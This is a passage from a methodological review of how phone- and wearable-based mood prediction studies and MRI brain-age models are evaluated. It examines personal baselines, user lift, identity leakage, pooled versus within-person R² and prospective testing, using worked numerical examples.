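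| Wrong predictions in 40 days | Population baseline | Personal baseline | Model | User lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (stressed on 30 days) | 30 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 points |
| Second person (stressed on 8 days) | 8 | 8 | 11 | −7.5 points |

The average user lift is zero, even though the model is wrong on 22.5% of all days and the population baseline on 47.5%. The average hides that the model improves predictions for the first person and makes them worse for the second.

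DeMasi and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether an average user lift could be due to chance. The usual version for a single set of numbers assumes that, if the model adds nothing, each person's lift is as likely to be negative as positive. It flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the new average is at least as high as the real one. For example, lifts of 6, 4 and −1 points average 3. Of the eight possible combinations of signs, two give an average of 3 or more, so p is 0.25. The test treats people as the independent units, so it avoids the false positives that Alve found when tests treated records as independent.

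A test on so few people can easily miss a real improvement. For stress in Friends and Family, the average lift was 1.82 points with p = .240, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 7 points, so an improvement of 5 points is still possible.

User lift also depends on how error is measured. Suppose a patient has four bad days in 40. The personal baseline predicts a good day every time and makes four errors. A model that detects two of the bad days and raises two false alarms also makes four errors, so its user lift is zero. A clinician would still prefer the model, because the baseline never predicts a bad day. When bad days are rare, a within-person AUC or the number of bad days detected would be more informative.

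In *An example of how false conclusions could be made*, DeMasi and Recht (2017) used location to predict whether 39 people felt more energetic than normal on a given day. Predictions tended to improve more over the personal baseline for people whose location varied more. If this preliminary result holds, phone monitoring may work worst for severely depressed patients, who often move around little and may need monitoring most.

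### How often studies report a personal baseline

DeMasi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies published since 2010 that used sensor data to predict people's repeated reports of their own stress or mood. Only about 23% of the studies they reviewed reported a personal baseline and about half reported a population baseline, so at least a quarter reported neither. The paper's best-known figure, 77%, is the share that did not report a personal baseline, but the paper's discussion describes it as the share that used a population baseline.

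When studies gave enough information to calculate a user lift, the models were usually only slightly better than the personal baseline and sometimes worse. This picture may be too favourable, since researchers have a reason to leave out a disappointing comparison. Only Asselbergs and colleagues had tested the improvement across people.

### Later days, distorted maps and new users

Leaving out one day at a time gives both the model and the baseline information from later days, as a random record split does. If a student becomes more stressed before exams, an average over the whole term includes some of that rise, but an average from the first month does not. A prospective test would make both the model and the baseline less accurate, so the user lift could rise or fall.

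The data also limit what the negative result can show. The publishers of Friends and Family had altered its coordinates to protect participants' privacy, so DeMasi and colleagues could only approximate the movement measures. Neither dataset was a clinical sample, and DeMasi and colleagues point out that people with mood disorders may vary more. If so, a personal baseline would be easier to beat.

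Someone who has just installed an app has no past reports, and so no personal baseline. But a personalised model should still be compared with a personal baseline, because the reports used to train the model also provide one. A few reports are enough. If a person's level is stable and their daily departures from it are independent, estimating that level from k reports multiplies the baseline's root mean squared error by √(1 + 1/k). For StudentLife stress, this gives an error of about 0.82 points after five reports and 0.79 after ten, close to the 0.75 for the full record.

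### Repeating the last answer

A person's latest report can also serve as a baseline. Allgaier and Pryss (2024) tested this in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, using seven datasets from health apps. Two were about tinnitus (ringing in the ears), one was about Covid symptoms, and four were about mental health, physical health and stress during the pandemic. The task was to predict a user's answer to one question in the next questionnaire.

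They compared random forests, which used the answers in the current questionnaire, with four simple rules. One user-level rule predicted the person's last answer, and the other predicted their average or most common answer so far. For a new user's first prediction, both used other people's answers. The two assessment-level rules ignored who had answered and predicted either the last answer from anyone or the typical answer from everyone. The test users were the last 20% to sign up.

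Allgaier and Pryss ranked eight methods in each dataset, with 1 as the best. The rules that ignored users came last, with average ranks of 6.9 and 7.7. Repeating the person's last answer had an average rank of 3.3, compared with 3.6 for the forest validated on separate users. When the researchers chose the test users at random, the order reversed, with 3.5 for the last answer and 3.1 for the forest. A different forest, whose validation ignored users, ranked higher in both comparisons, mainly because ignoring users made its results look more consistent and the score rewarded consistency.

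Knowing the person's earlier answers therefore helped a lot, and machine learning added little beyond that. But ranks do not measure the size of a difference, and the researchers had not tuned the forests. The inputs were questionnaire answers, so the results do not show how well phone sensors would do.

Which simple rule worked better seems to depend on the time between questionnaires. The last answer worked better than the person's average in all three apps where users typically answered again within a day, but the average worked better in three of the four studies with gaps of a week or more. A good or bad spell may last into the next morning but often ends within a week or two.

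### Personal baselines in 2026

Several recent studies make the comparison that most earlier ones lacked. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) followed 242 outpatients with disorders such as depression and anxiety. Over two weeks, the patients rated emotions such as sadness, fear and guilt up to eight times a day, while a watch and a phone recorded their heart rate, activity and location. Across 19,792 ratings, personalised models did much better than population models, but the best one did only marginally better than predicting each patient's average. This study addresses two of the limits of the 2017 work because it is larger and its participants were patients.

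*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) prospectively tested predictions on the last four ratings from each of 133 adults. Using each person's earlier average as the prediction gave an R² of 40% for negative feelings and 36% for positive ones. A transformer with all the available data reduced the average error for negative feelings from 0.66 to 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, a small but significant gain. For positive feelings, the error hardly changed (0.71 to 0.70) and R² fell to 32.5%. The transformer also received people's earlier ratings, so its gain over the average may not come entirely from the phone data.

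Zhu and colleagues call a person's average an essential benchmark and note that two earlier studies of momentary feelings had not used it. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* follows people with recurrent depression for up to a year. Its primary research question is how many patients have a model that beats their own baseline on later days. Some researchers have adopted the comparison, but these examples don't show how common it has become.

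Some recent papers still use chance as the baseline. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports AUCs significantly above 0.5 for 12 of 15 questions about people's current feelings and motivation. Comparison with chance can be a reasonable first test for new users, but a pooled AUC can exceed 0.5 just because the model separates people who are usually sad from people who are not.

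*EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of phone and wearable recordings, shows how well a few recent ratings predict a later one. In its prospective test, the task is to predict whether a rating is high or low relative to that user's own median in the training period. The average of all the user's earlier ratings had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.72 for arousal, disturbance, stress and pleasantness. The average of the user's ratings from the previous 24 hours did better on all four, at 0.69 to 0.75. Both averages were significantly more accurate than a model that used only current sensor data.

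## A year of phone data from 24 students: how much a participant number predicts

In a two-week study, a phone model may do little or no better than a personal baseline simply because people's moods change little in that time. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students at the University of Colorado Boulder for up to a year. Every afternoon, an app asked them to rate their sadness, happiness, pleasure and interest, irritability, and stress from 0 to 100. It also recorded their location and movement for one minute in every eleven and logged when they unlocked their phones.

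From each day's recordings, the researchers calculated 21 features, such as the number of unlocks, the distance travelled, the regularity of time spent at home and the estimated hours of sleep. They discarded days with too little sensor data and several months when a server malfunctioned, which left 2,786 of 8,218 days, or about 116 per student. They registered their analysis plan after collecting the data but before analysing them.

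All the models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained a general model on all the students' days together, using only the 21 features. A second version also used the participant number, so it could learn each student's usual ratings or apply different rules to different students. The researchers also trained a separate personal model for each student.

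### The number alone

The table shows the lowest and highest pooled R² across the five ratings, with days split at random.

| Model | Lowest R² | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| General model (phone features) | 0.141 | 0.383 |
| Phone features and participant number | 0.184 | 0.493 |
| Participant number alone | 0.171 | 0.499 |
| Personal models (phone features) | 0.216 | 0.536 |
| Personal models without features | 0.162 | 0.501 |

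In a comparison from the registered plan, adding the participant number to the general model improved predictions of all five ratings. In an exploratory comparison, the number alone predicted the ratings about as well as the number and all 21 features together, so data on location, movement and phone use added little or nothing. This points to a simple explanation for the improvement, which is that the number itself predicts the ratings. The registered comparison on its own would instead suggest that the same behaviour means different things in different students.

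A model given only the participant number can at best predict each student's average from the training days. It is therefore equivalent to a personal baseline, and the user lift over it was close to zero. Its R² also estimates the between-person share of the variance, which was about 50% for happiness and 17% for sadness. These figures assume that the highest and lowest R² values belong to the same ratings as in the model with features. Happiness looks easier to predict than sadness mainly because students differed more in how happy they usually were.

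Phanord and colleagues also measured how much each input mattered by shuffling its values across records and seeing how far performance dropped. For the participant number, the drop was 0.39 for sadness and 0.97 for happiness. A model that only predicted each student's average would show almost the same drops, about 0.34 and 1.00. Shuffling would give each record a random student's average, which adds twice the between-person variance to the squared error. If a is the between-person share of the variance, R² would fall from a to −a, a drop of 2a.

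Tests on later days give similar results. Zhu and colleagues tried a transformer that received participants' identities and phone data but no summary of their earlier ratings, and its errors did not differ significantly from those made by predicting each person's average. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), on a well-being app for workplaces, reports a mean squared error of 1.3 for the overall mean, 0.85 for personal means and 0.78 for its model. Personal means thus account for 0.45 of the 0.52 improvement.

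### How phone data can reveal the student

The general model did not use participant numbers as an input, yet its R² reached 0.383 under the random record split. When the researchers held out whole students, R² fell to between −0.11 and 0.01.

Phone features can be a proxy for a student's identity, as walking speed was in the example of the four walkers. If a student who unlocks their phone about 150 times a day is usually happy, a model can learn to predict happiness from frequent unlocking. The rule fails for a new student who unlocks just as often but is usually unhappy.

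The importance scores support this explanation. In the general model, the top four features for happiness scored 0.13 to 0.46. When the participant number was available, the top four scored only 0.05 to 0.07. Much of the information the features had contributed was apparently about who the student was.

Other studies have identified people from similar data. Xia, Barnett and colleagues, in *Mobile Footprinting*, summarised the movements of 41 adolescents and young adults with 22 daily measures, many of them like those in the student study. They split each person's roughly three months of data in half and matched the halves by how the measures correlated with each other. They matched 63% of people correctly, compared with 3% by chance. Success rates for individuals ranged from 4% to 99%. In *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age*, models trained on six days of app use identified the right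 person out of 780 more than a third of the time.

Both studies used richer information than the general model, which saw only one day's 21 features at a time. But the model's prediction would improve even if it could only narrow a day down to a few students who are all usually cheerful. Such narrowing is easier among 24 people than in a large group. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, which had 133 participants, phone data without identity predicted later ratings with an R² of only 5% for negative feelings and 11% for positive ones.

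A constant prediction scores below zero if the held-out students' average differs from the training average, so the negative scores for new students do not necessarily mean that the features made predictions worse. The paper compares the general model with a constant that scored −0.069 to −0.017. Those scores are too low for a random split of 2,786 days, where another constant in the paper scored about −0.001, so this constant was probably tested on held-out students. If so, the phone features made predictions for new students neither much better nor much worse.

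### Pooling the personal models

The personal models had the highest pooled scores, with R² from 0.216 to 0.536. But when the researchers scored each fold separately and averaged the results, R² was negative for all five ratings, from −0.163 to −0.061. (The paper's text describes this second calculation as pooling, but its figure captions describe averaging, which fits the numbers.)

The two calculations use different baselines, because R² compares a model with the mean of the records being scored. The baseline is the student's own mean in a fold from one student, but it is the overall mean when all students' records are pooled, and the overall mean is much easier to beat.

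Suppose two students each have a personal model, and both models get the direction of change wrong:

| | Happiness on three days | Predictions | Sum of squared errors | Sum of squared distances from the mean | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 20, 30, 40 | 32, 30, 28 | 288 | 200 | −0.44 |
| Second student | 70, 80, 90 | 82, 80, 78 | 288 | 200 | −0.44 |
| Both together | all six | all six | 576 | 4,150 | 0.86 |

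Each student's own average would predict better than their model, yet the pooled R² is 0.86. Neither model uses a participant number or any data from the other student. The pooled score still includes the differences between the students because the evaluator predicts each student's days with that student's own model.

A check by Phanord and colleagues shows the same effect in their data. They set every feature to zero, so the personal models could only predict a constant for each student. The pooled R² was still 0.162 to 0.501, while the average by fold was −0.081 to −0.038. The researchers suggest that the discrepancy arises because each student had too few days for reliable validation. Small samples do make R² erratic, but the gap is nearly as large without any phone data, so most of it must come from the change of baseline.

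Those slightly negative scores are about what a constant prediction should get. If a student's days are independent and each half contains m of them, using the mean of one half to predict each day in the other gives an expected R² of about −2/m. This is −0.03 with 58 days in each half, and more negative for students with fewer days.

The two kinds of score also appear side by side in the paper's main results. For sadness, the personal models have a correlation of 0.466 and an R² of −0.080. The square of 0.466 is 0.217, almost exactly the pooled R² of 0.216, so the correlation is evidently pooled and the R² of −0.080 is not. *Passive Sensing of Prediction of Moment-To-Moment Depressed Mood among Undergraduates* labels its scores more clearly. It reports a correlation of 0.587 across all records, which it notes includes differences between people, and a separate within-person average of 0.376.

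The personal models may have detected some real change. Their pooled squared error was about 6% to 7% lower than that of the versions without features, if the ends of the two ranges belong to the same ratings. Yet for at least three of the five ratings, the features lowered the R² averaged across folds. This can happen because students with large mood swings count for more in a pooled score. Suppose the features cut one student's mean squared error from 400 to 360 and raise another's from 4 to 8. The total error falls by 9%, but the first student's R² rises by only 0.1 while the second's falls by 1.

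Some students in this sample probably gave very steady ratings, since average irritability was only 14 out of 100, and irritability had the lowest R² by fold. Phone data could therefore be useful for some students and useless for others, but an average cannot show how many are in each group.

### Was the model with the number the best?

Phanord and colleagues conclude that the model with features and participant number offers the best balance of accuracy and stability. They call it stable because its R² was about the same when calculated by fold (0.177 to 0.500) as when pooled. But each of its folds mixed days from all the students, so a model could raise both scores by telling students apart. The test was harder for the personal models, because each of their folds contained only one student. They also trained on half of a student's days, while the group models trained on four-fifths of all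 days. The model with the participant number might also score below zero if the researchers evaluated it one student at a time.

Even by the paper's own measures, the participant number alone did just as well. Its R² ranged from 0.169 to 0.498 across folds, and it requires no location tracking. The researchers acknowledge in the abstract that the number supplied most of the model's predictive power, which is hard to reconcile with recommending the model for its balance.

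In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) emphasise the participant number's contribution rather than the supposed balance. They conclude from the study that the benefit of personalisation depends on what a model personalises. A model can learn that one participant usually reports more distress than another without learning how either one's distress responds to changes in behaviour. This is a fair reading of the model with the participant number, but the review does not discuss the personal models, which had more freedom to learn such responses and gave mixed results.

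Bi and colleagues also warn that many days of data per person cannot make up for having few people when the aim is to draw conclusions about a population. Phanord and colleagues give standard errors of 0.005 to 0.019 for the group models' R², but these measure how much the score varied among random folds of the same students' days, not how much it would vary with 24 different students. Zhu and colleagues resampled whole participants instead, and even with 133 people, the 95% interval for the R² of personal averages ran from 20% to 48% for positive feelings. The failure on new students is also provisional, because a general model might improve with many more people to learn from, as the PTSD diary models apparently did.

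Because the folds were random, we can't tell whether any of these models could predict a student's later mood. Phanord and colleagues write that the general model did better than a constant at predicting "future outcomes for known individuals", but its training data included days after the ones it predicted.

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* shows how much this can matter. The study trained personal models on at least 60 days of data from each of 11 patients and tested them on windows of up to 30 later days. Linear models beat the baseline, which was the patient's earlier average, in 8 patients. Random forests also beat it in 8, though not all the same ones. With only 11 patients, the 95% interval for this proportion is 43% to 90%. For one patient, the linear model's R² was on average 15 units higher than the baseline's, because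 the patient's earlier average predicted later ratings very poorly.

However, the models also received the time elapsed since the start of the study, so they could have improved on the baseline by following a gradual rise or fall in symptoms, without using data from the phone or watch. Comparing them with a baseline that also follows these trends, such as the average of the patient's last two weeks of ratings, would show how much the sensors contributed.

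## Depression severity forecast for people already observed

After a patient has rated their depression for several months, a model can estimate that patient's usual level well. A clinician wants to know whether phone data can show when the patient departs from that level in the following weeks, and answering this requires a prospective test.

*Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Balliu, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) is one of the larger tests of this kind. The researchers followed students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had mild to severe symptoms and were receiving online support or treatment from a clinician for up to 40 weeks. The analysis covers 183 students with at least five assessments. Each assessment was an adaptive questionnaire, which chose its questions based on earlier answers and gave a severity score from 0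 to 100. The median student completed 13, about ten days apart. Phones recorded location, screen use and calls, and the researchers turned these data into 1,325 daily measures, many of them averages over up to 30 days.

The researchers trained linear models on the first 70% of each student's record and tested them on the rest. The ranges below cover four ways of filling the gaps between assessments. The error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores, as a percentage of the actual score.

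| Model | Pooled R² | Median student's error |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | under 5% | 20.1–23.0% |
| One model with a personal starting level for each student | 30–46% | 14.5–20.4% |
| A separate model for each student | 37–66% | 13.3–18.9% |

With the smoothest way of filling the gaps, the separate models had an R² of 84.2% one week after training ended. It stayed at 80% or more for three weeks and was 73.2% at four weeks. R² here is the squared correlation, so it ignores errors in level. For example, a model that predicts 20, 30 and 40 when the real scores are 60, 70 and 80 has an R² of 100%.

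The models estimated a student's depression severity up to three weeks after the last score used in training, using phone data on the student's behavior at the time. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting severity up to three weeks in advance, but the models could not warn a clinician today of a relapse in three weeks, because they need phone data from those weeks. They could still spare patients some questionnaires.

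### A weak personal baseline

Balliu and colleagues gave each baseline model only a starting level and the day of the study, so it extended the student's past trend. Adding the phone data reduced the average percentage error by 65.7% but raised the pooled R² by only 7.1%. The baseline's R² must therefore have been about 60%.

The 65.7% reflects the weakness of the baseline more than the value of the phone data. The baseline missed the median student's scores by 40% to 41%, while the single model for everyone, which hardly distinguished one student from another, missed by 20% to 23%. A baseline built on a student's own past should not do so much worse than nearly the same guess for everybody. It may have done so because it extended each student's past trend. Many students improved during treatment, and a line that falls from 80 to 50 over 20 weeks will reach 38 eight weeks later, even if the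 student has levelled off at 50.

The model with personal starting levels is a fairer comparison. It includes a rough estimate of how depressed each student usually is, and its phone data probably contributed little, because the same model did badly without the starting levels. Replacing it with separate models reduced the median student's error by only 7% to 8%, if the matching ends of the two ranges come from the same method of filling gaps. Balliu and colleagues attribute a large part of the separate models' advantage to better estimates of each student's usual mood.

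Balliu and colleagues do not report how many students had a model that beat their own average or their last score, so it is hard to say how many gained. Predicted and actual scores had a significant positive correlation for 113 of 143 students (79%) under at least one way of filling the gaps, but this count does not compare the predictions with the baseline. The paper also calls the phone data useful for 74% to 77% of the cohort without giving a criterion. The median student's error fell by more than half, so at least half of the students gained something, but only against this weak baseline.

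The gains over the baseline were largest for students whose scores varied most. Their scores give a model more change to detect, but extending a trend is also likely to produce the largest errors for them, so this result does not show whether the phone data improved their forecasts.

### Curves through sparse scores

The phones produced data every day, but the questionnaires produced a score only about every ten days. To give every day a score, Balliu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) to each student's scores. They fitted the training curve to the training scores alone, which kept later scores out of training. But they fitted the test curve to the whole record, so the training scores helped determine the "actual" values that the model had to predict.

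This matters most just after training ends. Questionnaires are ten days apart, so the first test week often contains no real score, and the curve there runs from the last training score towards the next one. Part of the 84.2% therefore reflects how little a smooth curve changes in a week. One of the other gap-filling methods carried the last score forward until the next questionnaire. Under that method, the "actual" value in the first days of the test is the last training score, so repeating that score would predict those days perfectly.

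Smoothing also makes the later weeks easier to predict. In the version with the best results, the curve's flexibility depended on how many severity categories, such as mild or moderate, a student had passed through during training. For a student with two categories, the curve had two degrees of freedom, so it was a straight line. Any prediction that moves steadily in the right direction correlates perfectly with a straight line. Every model had the day of the study as an input, and a 30-day average of phone use also changes slowly because it shares 29 days with the previous day's average.

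The pooled R² was 66.4% with these curves and 36.9% when the researchers carried scores forward. Balliu and colleagues explain that slow changes are easier to predict than weekly ones. They also argue that a smooth curve may be closer to a student's true severity, since any single questionnaire is noisy. That is a good reason to smooth the training scores, but testing against students' actual questionnaire scores is more convincing.

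Smoothing also increases the between-person share of the variance. Differences between students, including their treatment group, accounted for about 52% of the variance in the original scores. If smoothing removed half of the remaining 48%, those differences would account for 52/76, or 68%, of the variance in the smoothed curves. Predicting each student's average would then be enough to match the best pooled R².

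The filled-in days also make it easier for a student's correlation to reach significance. Thirty per cent of 13 assessments is about four real scores. Even with five real scores, a correlation has to be about 0.81 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, but with 50 daily values treated as independent, 0.23 is enough.

Balliu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original scores without filling gaps, and the separate models again beat their baseline. The curves therefore cannot explain the whole gain, though this comparison used the same weak baseline.

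### Sixty minutes with the same label

Neighbouring records distort an evaluation more when researchers split them at random between training and test sets. Bautista-Salinas, Roca González and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities*, gave four people aged 55 to 67 a wristband that measured movement, heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. Over about two weeks, each person rated their mood 42 to 64 times. In the version that worked best, each rating labelled the hour of data around it, which was cut into one-minute records, so one rating produced about 60 records with the same label.

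The researchers trained a separate model for each person. When they randomly assigned 75% of the person's records to training, the best model predicted the correct mood 90% of the time. When they held out one whole day at a time, accuracy was below 40%.

Each model used records from only one person, so recognising the person cannot explain the 90%. But the model could recognise the hour a record came from. Almost every test record had dozens of neighbours in the training data from the same rating, and a person's heart rate and skin temperature usually change little from one minute to the next. The model could find the closest training record and copy its label.

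An accuracy below 40% may be no better than a personal baseline. The best result under the random split came from a participant with three moods, and always guessing the most common of three moods would be right at least a third of the time. Bautista-Salinas and colleagues point out that the held-out day was new to the model and that earlier research suggests collecting data for longer, so the wristband's predictions might improve with two months of data. The training data also included days after the one being tested, which a real forecast could not use.

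### Eleven patients and their own averages

The MONDY study, reported in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, avoids most of these problems. Its patients rated two core symptoms of depression every evening, so the study did not need to fit curves to estimate severity between ratings. When tested on later days, linear models and random forests each predicted the ratings more accurately than the patient's earlier average did for 8 of the 11 patients.

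Most of the gains were small. The outcome is the sum of two ratings, each from 0 to 10, so it runs from 0 to 20.

| Change in average error compared with the patient's own average | Linear models | Random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.5 points | 2 patients | 2 patients |
| Fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points | 1 | 4 |
| Fell by less than 0.2 points | 6 | 3 |
| Rose | 2 | 2 |

The same two patients had the largest gains with both methods, from 0.75 to 1.23 points. Among the eight patients with a significant gain, the smallest gain was 0.05 points for linear models and 0.12 for random forests, differences that few patients would notice.

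The number of patients whose forecasts improved is also less certain than it looks. The researchers tested each model on ten later periods and repeated this five times from slightly different starting points, so the repeats largely reused the same days. Their significance test resampled all these periods as if they were independent. If each patient supplied only about ten independent periods, a rough recalculation from the reported averages and spreads leaves four linear models and six random forests with a clear gain.

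The researchers had planned to analyse a model further only if its R² was at least 0.30 and its average error was below one point. No patient's model met both conditions, so they tested instead for any improvement over the baseline. They disclose this change and warn that beating the baseline does not make a prediction clinically useful. The sensors seemed to add information for some patients, but not enough to reach the accuracy the researchers had hoped for.

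### Evidence of tracking within people

In *Passive Sensing of Prediction of Moment-To-Moment Depressed Mood among Undergraduates*, Jacobson and Chung (2020) tried to predict changes in mood from one hour to the next. The 31 students, most of whom reported very severe depression, rated their sadness and loneliness every waking hour for a week. The correlation between predicted and reported mood within each student averaged 0.376 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.73, compared with 0.587 when all students' data were pooled. The within-person average is modest, corresponding to about 14% of the variance in a person's ratings.

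For each hour, Jacobson and Chung trained a new model on only the preceding 24 hours of data. This kept later records out of the training window, but they could have entered through the treatment of missing ratings. The study has 4,464 hourly predictions but only 1,982 real ratings, so at least 56% of the values to be predicted were statistical estimates. Jacobson and Chung do not explain whether those estimates drew on later hours or on the phone data. If they drew on the phone data, they would be easier to predict from that data than real ratings.

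The models also relied mostly on other people's data, although they are described as "idiographically-weighted". Each person's own records had a weight of 1 and everyone else's had a weight of 0.2. With 30 other people in the data, a person's own records made up about a seventh of the total weight. Some of the tracking may therefore come from patterns that many students share, such as feeling lonelier at certain times of day.

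Jacobson and Chung checked whether the model was just carrying the previous hour's mood forward. After they controlled for the previous hour's value, the model's predictions were still clearly related to the ratings. This supports the claim that the model followed change, although the check used the same filled-in values. They did not compare the model's errors with those from predicting each person's last rating or average.

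The within-person correlations are higher in Chung, Gillis and colleagues (2025), *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness*. The study followed 56 outpatients with psychotic or mood disorders, who answered a 32-item phone survey each day and had roughly monthly interviews with a trained rater. A model estimated the rater's depression score from the patient's survey answers in the two weeks before the interview. In the 28 patients with at least five assessments, the median within-person correlation was 0.58. The mean was lower, at 0.48, so a minority of patients had much weaker correlations.

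This test was cross-sectional and did not forecast scores for people already observed, so the training data held no earlier or later records of the patient. It is still good evidence of tracking, because the model could not learn a patient's usual score and could use only what the patient had reported in those two weeks.

Slow recovery alone could produce a within-person correlation. Some patients joined the study as they left hospital, and if their survey and interview results both improved steadily afterwards, the two would correlate even if the model missed every shorter rise and fall. Chung and colleagues therefore also compared predicted and actual changes from one interview to the next. These correlated at 0.49, which a shared slow trend would not easily produce.

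The model's task is easier than predicting severity from phone sensor data, because patients told the app whether they felt lonely, upset or stressed, and the rater then asked them about similar feelings. The model did badly where the survey had few relevant questions. For the negative symptoms of psychosis, such as loss of motivation, the within-person correlation was 0.02. On the depression scale, the average error was 5.6 points, just under the 6 to 9 points that count as a clinically meaningful change.

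It is also hard to tell from these data which patients the model suits. If a patient's true correlation is 0.5 and there are ten assessments, the observed correlation could easily fall anywhere from −0.2 to 0.86. Much of the variation among the 28 patients could be due to chance.

### What a forecast has to beat

A prospective test shows whether a model would have worked with the information available at the time, provided that no later data were used to fit curves or estimate missing values. It does not show what the model learned. A model can do well on later days by relying on the patient's usual level, as in the prospective test by Ganesan and colleagues, or by continuing a trend.

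Suppose a patient's score falls steadily from 80 to 50 over 20 weeks of training data, averaging 65. Over the next four weeks, the scores are 48, 52, 52 and 48.

| Prediction | Values for the four weeks | Average error | Correlation within the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training scores | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 15 | none |
| Last training score | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | none |
| Model that continues the trend | 48.5, 47, 45.5, 44 | 4 | 0 |
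| Model with the right changes at the wrong level | 68, 72, 72, 68 | 20 | 1 |

The model that continues the trend reduces the error by 73% compared with the patient's average, but its within-person correlation of 0 shows that it doesn't identify which weeks are worse than others. The last model has a perfect correlation, but a clinician who took its forecast of 72 at face value would think that the patient had relapsed. Only the comparison of errors reveals this. A prospective test therefore needs both a personal baseline and a within-person score. When patients are in treatment and likely to improve, the baseline should include their latest score as well as their average.

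*Just in Time or Just a Guess*, an article on validating models meant to offer people help when they need it, uses simulations to show how much a pooled score can mislead. In one, a model had a pooled AUC of 0.82 but an average AUC within people of 0.54, so it could identify who needed help but was only slightly better than chance at identifying when they needed it. In another comparison, a model had an AUC of 0.82, but a simple baseline reached 0.96.

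In *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, Langener, Bringmann and colleagues (2024) studied 11 Dutch students who rated their mood five times a day for four weeks. Separate models used phone data and the students' reports of their social contacts to predict the next three ratings from the latest 15 to 30. The best model predicted positive feelings more accurately than the student's average in the training window for 9 of the 11 students, and negative feelings for 10. The within-student correlation averaged 0.33 for both.

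The predictions were weak despite those counts, with an average R² of only 0.06. The models beat the baseline at predicting negative feelings for ten students, but for three of them R² was below zero, so always predicting the student's average over the test period would have been more accurate still. The baseline was an average of 15 to 30 recent ratings, which is unsteady and fairly easy to beat. Langener and colleagues also tried up to 36 combinations of inputs and time windows for each student and reported the one with the best test results, so even 0.06 is probably too high an estimate for a model chosen in advance.

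## Brain age and Parkinsonian gait: accuracy across people and change over time

The studies of mood and symptoms measured each person many times, so researchers could check whether predictions tracked changes within a person. Researchers usually train brain-age models on one scan per person, and they judge the models by how accurately they predict other people's ages. Many still use the predictions to say how fast one person's brain is ageing.

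To build such a model, researchers take magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of thousands of people and reduce each scan to numbers, such as the thickness of the cortex or the volume of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). The model learns to predict age from these numbers. Older people tend to have a thinner cortex and larger ventricles, so a scan with those features gets a higher predicted age. The brain-age gap is the predicted age minus the actual age. These models overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, so researchers correct for the typical error at each age.

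A 70-year-old whose scan resembles that of a typical 76-year-old has a brain-age gap of six years. Larger gaps are associated with poorer cognitive health and earlier death, and researchers came to describe a positive gap as accelerated ageing.

### Three histories behind one gap

A single scan cannot show acceleration, because acceleration is a kind of change. *Individual variations in 'brain age' relate to early-life factors* (Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes three histories that could lead to the same gap. The table gives invented figures for three people who each have a six-year gap at age 70.

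| Gap in years | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 | Age 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain has differed since early life | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brain has aged 12% too fast since age 20 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Illness at 55 damaged the brain, normal ageing otherwise | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Only the second person is ageing faster than normal at 70. A treatment that slows ageing might help that person, but the other two would have no excess ageing to slow.

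A more accurate model does not solve the problem. If a model predicted everyone's age perfectly, every gap would be zero, including the second person's. The measurements that best predict age change at the same rate in everyone, so they contain no information about who is ageing faster.

Accuracy across people is also weak evidence that a model can detect aging within one person. In a UK Biobank sample whose ages had a standard deviation of 7.4 years, with two scans about 2.6 years apart, roughly 97% of the variance in age lies between people. By the formula for the pooled correlation, a model could detect none of the change over those 2.6 years and its pooled correlation would be almost as high.

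### Scanning the same people again

Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues trained their main model on 365 structural measurements from each of 38,682 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They tested it on 1,372 other participants who had two scans an average of 2.3 years apart. Predicted and actual age correlated at 0.82, with an average error of 3.31 years.

If the gap reflects ongoing faster ageing, it should grow faster in people who have a larger one. The researchers therefore compared each person's average gap over the two scans with its yearly change. Using only the first scan would bias the comparison, because a scan that looks too old by chance will usually look younger the next time. For each additional year of gap, the yearly change was 0.016 years lower (p = .04), a tiny effect in the opposite direction to the prediction. With a second algorithm, a form of linear regression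 called LASSO, the yearly change was 0.003 years lower per year of gap, which was not significant.

The result was similar in Lifebrain, a collection of European and Australian studies. The researchers trained a model on 1,792 people and tested it on 1,500 others, who had two to eight scans over up to 11.2 years. The slope was −0.007 and again not significant. Restricting the analysis to the 424 people with more than four years of follow-up did not change the result, so the short interval in UK Biobank is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

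All three analyses ruled out a positive slope above 0.010. The second person in the table has a gap of six years that grows by 0.12 years annually, a slope of 0.02. The study therefore rules out the idea that gaps in general arise from steady differences in ageing since age 20. It is less decisive about a mixture, because the slope would be only about 0.007 if such differences produced a third of the variance in the gap and stable differences produced the rest.

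An individual's change in brain-age gap between two scans is also very noisy. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 years for the gap across people and about 2.2 years for its change over 2.3 years. Someone whose brain aged 10% too fast would add only 0.23 years to the gap in that time.

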